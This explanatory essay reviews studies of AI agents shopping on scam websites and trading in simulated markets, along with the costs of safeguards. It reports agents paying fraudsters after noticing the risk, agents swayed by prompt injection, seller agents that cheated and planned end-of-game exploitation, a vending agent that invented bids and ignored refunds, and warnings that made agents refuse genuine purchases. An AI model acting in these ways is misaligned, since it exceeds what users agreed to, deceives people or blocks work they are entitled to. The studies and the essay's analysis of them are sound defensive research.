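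Each of six models controlled a web browser and received an ordinary request, such as booking a rental or buying a course. The agent began on the website and could take up to 60 actions. Wu and colleagues sorted the results on scam sites into three groups:

- Deceived: the agent took the final step, such as paying or submitting a password, even if it also warned the user.
- Detected: the agent did not take that step and told the user that the site was fraudulent or suspicious.
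- Failed: the agent neither took the step nor gave a warning, for example because it got stuck.

Many real scam sites show no clear sign of fraud until after the victim has paid. To give the agents a fair test, the researchers made sure every site showed a warning sign, such as a rental deposit that would not count towards the rent, before the final step. On about half the sites, they had to add one themselves. Agents may therefore do worse on the real web.

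In a separate test, the researchers asked the same models to look around each site and judge whether it was legitimate or a scam. The table shows both sets of results.

| Model | Deceived | Completed genuine tasks | Recognised scams when asked | False alarms when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 100% | 100% | 9% |
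| Kimi K3 | 23% | 100% | 99% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 96% | 99% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 100% | 98% | 6% |

All the models completed nearly all the genuine tasks, so the ones that avoided most scams did not do so by refusing everything. Several are their makers' smaller models, though, and the results may not carry over to larger ones. The study also had no human participants, so it can't show whether agents are easier to deceive than people.

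About half the scam sites deceived none of the six models, and 13 deceived all of them. The most effective fifth of the sites accounted for 67% of the deceptions. These sites mostly looked like ordinary shops or services and asked for an ordinary payment. An average deception rate may therefore be a poor estimate of the risk from a well-made fake shop.

### Recognising a scam and paying anyway

Wu and colleagues found that models recognised 97% of the scam sites when asked to judge them, but stopped and warned the user only 75% of the time when carrying out a task. The models even recognised 95% of the sites that had deceived them during a task.

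The direct question may have made the models more suspicious by raising the possibility of fraud. But they called at most 9% of the legitimate sites scams, so they were not simply giving the answer the question suggested. The question also changed their task from buying something to assessing the site, which meant looking for signs of fraud instead of the next button. After the warning sign appeared, deceived agents typically took only two more actions to finish the task. They opened a page with the site's terms, reviews or contact details in just 13 of 492 deceptions.

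In 220 of the 492 deceptions (45%), the agent mentioned a specific risk and then took the final step anyway. In one case, the agent questioned a deposit payable to a private owner and then paid it.

These agents most often explained their choice by saying that the user had asked for the task. Some treated a spending limit as approval for any fee below it. Other agents, given the same request, noticed the same risk and concluded that the user had not agreed to the website's terms. These explanations may not be the real causes of the models' choices, but they raise a practical problem, because a user who asks for a rental booking has not agreed to every condition the landlord's website adds later.

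The agents might also have paid because they thought the money was imaginary. To test this, the researchers told three of the models that their payments were real and irreversible. This turned a deception into a warning in 77 cases and a warning into a deception in 61, so the overall deception rate barely changed.

A model could in principle call a site a scam and still have a reason to pay, because the break-even scam probability may be very high. One investment site promised a total return of 8,000% after 450 days and displayed a fabricated endorsement by Elon Musk. Five of the six agents invested $200. If the return included the deposit, the site promised $16,000, a gain of $15,800. The break-even scam probability would then be 15,800/16,000, or 98.75%, so someone maximising expected value should still pay even if she was 98% sure that the site was a scam.

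This argument sets the probability of a scam too low. Hardly any genuine investment offers such a return, so the promise should have made the agents much more than 98% sure that the site was a scam. But the researchers recorded only whether a model called a site a scam, not the probability it assigned, so we can't tell whether the agents reasoned in this way. The argument also fails for an ordinary purchase. If an item costs $100 and is worth $120 to the user, she gains $20 if the shop is genuine and loses $100 if it is a scam. The expected value is positive only if the probability of a scam is below 16.7%, so an agent that judges the shop to be probably fraudulent should not pay.

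Large promises did not always deceive the agents. Prize scams succeeded in 3% to 19% of cases, depending on the model, and investment scams in 11% to 58%.

### Why agents protected passwords better than money

Agents went ahead with 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for login details, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Even after raising a concern, agents paid in 328 of 1,433 cases (23%) but gave up sensitive information in only 3 of 360 (1%).

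The user's request may explain part of the difference. Someone who asks an agent to buy a chair expects it to spend money, but not to reveal a password. This can't explain all of the difference, because the agents never submitted a password, security code or wallet recovery phrase to a scam site when the user's own instructions included one. They may have learned a firm rule about secrets during training, but none about unexpected fees. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

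The break-even rule also supports more caution with passwords. Suppose a genuine transaction is worth $50 to the user. If a scam would cost her $100, the agent should accept a scam probability of up to 50/150, or 33%. If the scammer could use her password to take $10,000, the limit is 50/10,050, or 0.5%. The agents' greater caution with passwords was therefore sensible, even if they did not calculate the loss. But that caution doesn't excuse the payments they made for non-existent goods or implausible investments.

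### A one-sentence warning

The most effective change that Wu and colleagues tried was to add one sentence to the user's request, with a warning that a website might be fraudulent and an instruction to check before paying or giving out information. In tests on Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash, this reduced the average deception rate from about 25% to less than 2%. On tasks that involved a payment, the rate fell from 34% to 2%.

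The warning worked whether or not the agent had previously noticed a problem. Agents had named a risk in 132 of the cases where they were deceived, and with the warning they detected the deception in 130 of these. They also detected it in 146 of the 155 cases where they had not named a risk. The warning therefore seems to have made agents look more carefully as well as act on concerns they already had.

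The warning also made two of the three models refuse some genuine purchases. Without it, all three completed all 53 tasks on the legitimate sites. When warned, Kimi still completed all of them, DeepSeek completed 52 and Qwen completed 49. Overall completion fell by 3 percentage points, much less than the 24-point fall in deception.

The small loss can still matter, because genuine purchases usually far outnumber fraudulent ones. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 purchases of $100 each, and 20 of them (2%, an invented figure) are on scam sites. It loses an average of $220 (2.2 × $100) at a deception rate of 11%, and $700 at 35%.

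The next table shows each model's results applied to these 1,000 purchases, under the generous assumption that the warning would stop every scam. The last column is the loss to scams divided by the number of genuine purchases that the warning would block. The warning is worthwhile if a blocked purchase would have been worth less than this amount to the user, after subtracting its price.

| Model | Loss to scams without the warning | Genuine purchases blocked | Warning is worthwhile if a blocked purchase is worth less than |
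|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $700 | 18 | $38 |
| Kimi K3 | $460 | 0 | any amount |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | $360 | 74 | $5 |

These figures are very rough. With only 53 legitimate sites, one more refusal would add 18 blocked purchases to the table. The result also depends on how common scams are. If only 0.2% of the purchases were on scam sites, the warning would save DeepSeek's user at most $70, and it would be worthwhile only if a blocked purchase was worth less than about $4.

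When an agent blocks a purchase, the user may lose less than its full value. If the agent explains its concern and she can complete the order herself, she may lose only a minute. But if the agent was trying to buy the last ticket for a concert, she may lose the ticket.

### Markets where agents buy and sell

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran markets in which an older language model, GPT-4o, played both buyers and sellers. Sellers knew the quality of their goods, but buyers could see only the advertised quality and the seller's ratings.

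In the simulation, a seller earned $4 from an honestly described high-quality item and $6 from a low-quality item advertised as high-quality. Some sellers cheated without being told to. When asked about their plans, all of the sellers described exploiting the end of the simulation, when bad ratings could no longer hurt future sales.

The researchers then let sellers attach a warrant, a deposit that a seller forfeits if a buyer proves the description false. For a high-quality item, the deposit was $8 and a challenge cost the buyer $1. A seller who cheated and was successfully challenged lost $2 instead of gaining $6. If the chance of such a challenge is q, cheating earns 6 − 8q dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from honest trade whenever q is above 25%.

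Warrants reduced average counterfeit sales from 45.8 to 14.0 even as total sales rose from 357 to about 462, so the counterfeit share fell from about 13% to 3%. Buyers' total gains nearly doubled, and sellers also earned more. Warrants help because they make false promises expensive, whereas a mugger can promise any sum at no cost.

The results varied considerably between the five runs of each market, and the warrants did not always prevent cheating. In a version where sellers received messages about a price war, counterfeit sales averaged 8.0 with warrants and 9.8 without, though buyers were still better off with warrants.

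*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Microsoft researchers, studied persuasion in a larger simulated market. Agents representing customers searched for businesses, asked questions, negotiated and paid. Some businesses tried to influence them with fake awards, claims of thousands of satisfied customers, or warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, which means putting instructions to the agent in text it reads.

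Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt at manipulation, according to DIGIT. InfoQ (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most attempts but was vulnerable to strong prompt injection. Under those attacks, GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent all their payments to the manipulative business. The two smaller models also paid it more in response to ordinary persuasion, such as claims of authority or popularity. These were 2025 models, so the results are better evidence that agents differ in how well they resist manipulation than of how well current agents resist it.

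A buyer's instructions can also greatly affect whether it pays. In Squire (2026), *I Do Intend to Deliver*, ten models acted out an advance-fee scam, and the buyers, which were also models, paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%). The buyers played assigned personas who wanted the item and were willing to pay under certain conditions, so the figure does not show how often people or ordinary shopping agents would pay. When the seller went along with the scam, three of the four personas paid 87% to 92% of the time, while the fourth, who wanted some way to check the seller's identity, paid 21% of the time.

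Tests where an agent runs a vending business give less direct evidence about scams. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a year-long simulation with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs, which created the simulation, estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. The only score is the final bank balance. Because that depends on prices and stock as well as on how the agent handles suppliers, a low score doesn't show that the agent fell for a fraud.

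Agents may also cheat others in these tests. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 in a competitive version. It also invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, so a higher balance doesn't necessarily mean that people can trust an agent.

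An agent can lose money without being deceived. In 2025, Anthropic let an agent called Claudius run a small shop. The company reports, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that customers talked the agent into discounts and free goods, including a tungsten cube. Its largest loss came from buying metal cubes and selling them at a loss. A rule against selling below cost would have prevented these losses, but a fraud detector would not have.

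### Safeguards and their costs

Since models recognise more scams when asked directly, developers could require a separate check before any payment. A second model, or the same model in a new session, would judge only whether the offer was legitimate. An optional check may not be enough. When Wu and colleagues allowed Kimi and Qwen to consult other websites, including services that verify sites, neither did so in 100 attempts.

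At the average rates Wu and colleagues found for the six models, a check before each purchase would flag about 19 of the 20 scam purchases in the earlier illustration, along with 41 of the 980 genuine ones, so about two thirds of its flags would be false alarms. These figures are estimates, because the study did not test a check followed by a purchase.

If the check blocked every flagged purchase, it would prevent at most $435 in losses, the average loss for the six models. That would be worthwhile only if a blocked genuine purchase was worth less than about $11 to the user. If the check asked the user about flagged purchases instead, she would have to decide on about 60 of every 1,000 purchases but could still complete the genuine ones.

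*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division of work, called supervised autonomy. The agent handles approved kinds of transaction within strict limits, and a person decides about exceptions. An unexpected fee, a private payee or a recurring charge could count as an exception. This would address the agents' tendency to treat the original request as permission for anything the website adds.

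Asking for confirmation helps only if the user sees the reason for concern. In 220 deceptions, agents had noticed a risk and written a message with the final action, but in 164 of these they mentioned the risk only in their private reasoning. A request such as "Confirm payment of $150?" would leave out the risk. Even a good explanation won't prevent every loss, since participants in the phishing experiments described earlier misjudged about a third of the emails. Users may also approve requests without reading them if they receive too many.

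Another safeguard is to limit how much one mistake can cost. Some payment standards for agents include spending limits and let users withdraw an agent's authority. A limit on each purchase should come with a limit on total spending, because a fraudster can split a large demand into small ones. Limits also block large genuine purchases, and they offer little protection if the agent reveals a password to the rest of the account. They do not solve Pascal's mugging either, because an agent without bounded utility or a probability cutoff might spend its whole allowance on the most extravagant promise.

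Escrow also reduces the loss, because a third party holds the money until the goods arrive and the buyer can get most of it back if they don't. Suppose escrow would return $90 after a scam involving the item priced at $100 and worth $120. The possible loss falls from $100 to $10, and the break-even scam probability rises from 16.7% to 20/30, or 67%, so the agent can accept many offers that would otherwise be too risky.

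Someone still has to decide whether the seller delivered what was promised. Some systems give this job to another AI agent, which an attacker could also manipulate. Mao and colleagues describe several of the standards as drafts or only partly available in early 2026. They cite an unaudited estimate that agents on one platform had exchanged more than $3 million without escrow or verification.

Developers also need to test their safeguards on genuine offers, since an agent that refused everything would never be deceived. ScamWorld's 53 legitimate sites are too few to measure a low false-alarm rate. A model that raises no false alarms on them could still plausibly have a true rate as high as 5.5%, which would affect 54 of the 980 genuine purchases. A developer would need about 300 legitimate sites without a false alarm to be similarly confident that the rate was below 1%.

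The choice of genuine offers matters as well as the number. ScamWorld had fabricated reviews and other false signs of trustworthiness only on its scam sites, which made them easier to tell apart from the legitimate ones. A harder test would include genuine offers that look suspicious, such as a very cheap flight with uncomfortable seats or a charity that gives away a year's salary. It would also include scams with ordinary prices and no obvious warning signs, since the sites that looked most ordinary deceived the agents most often.
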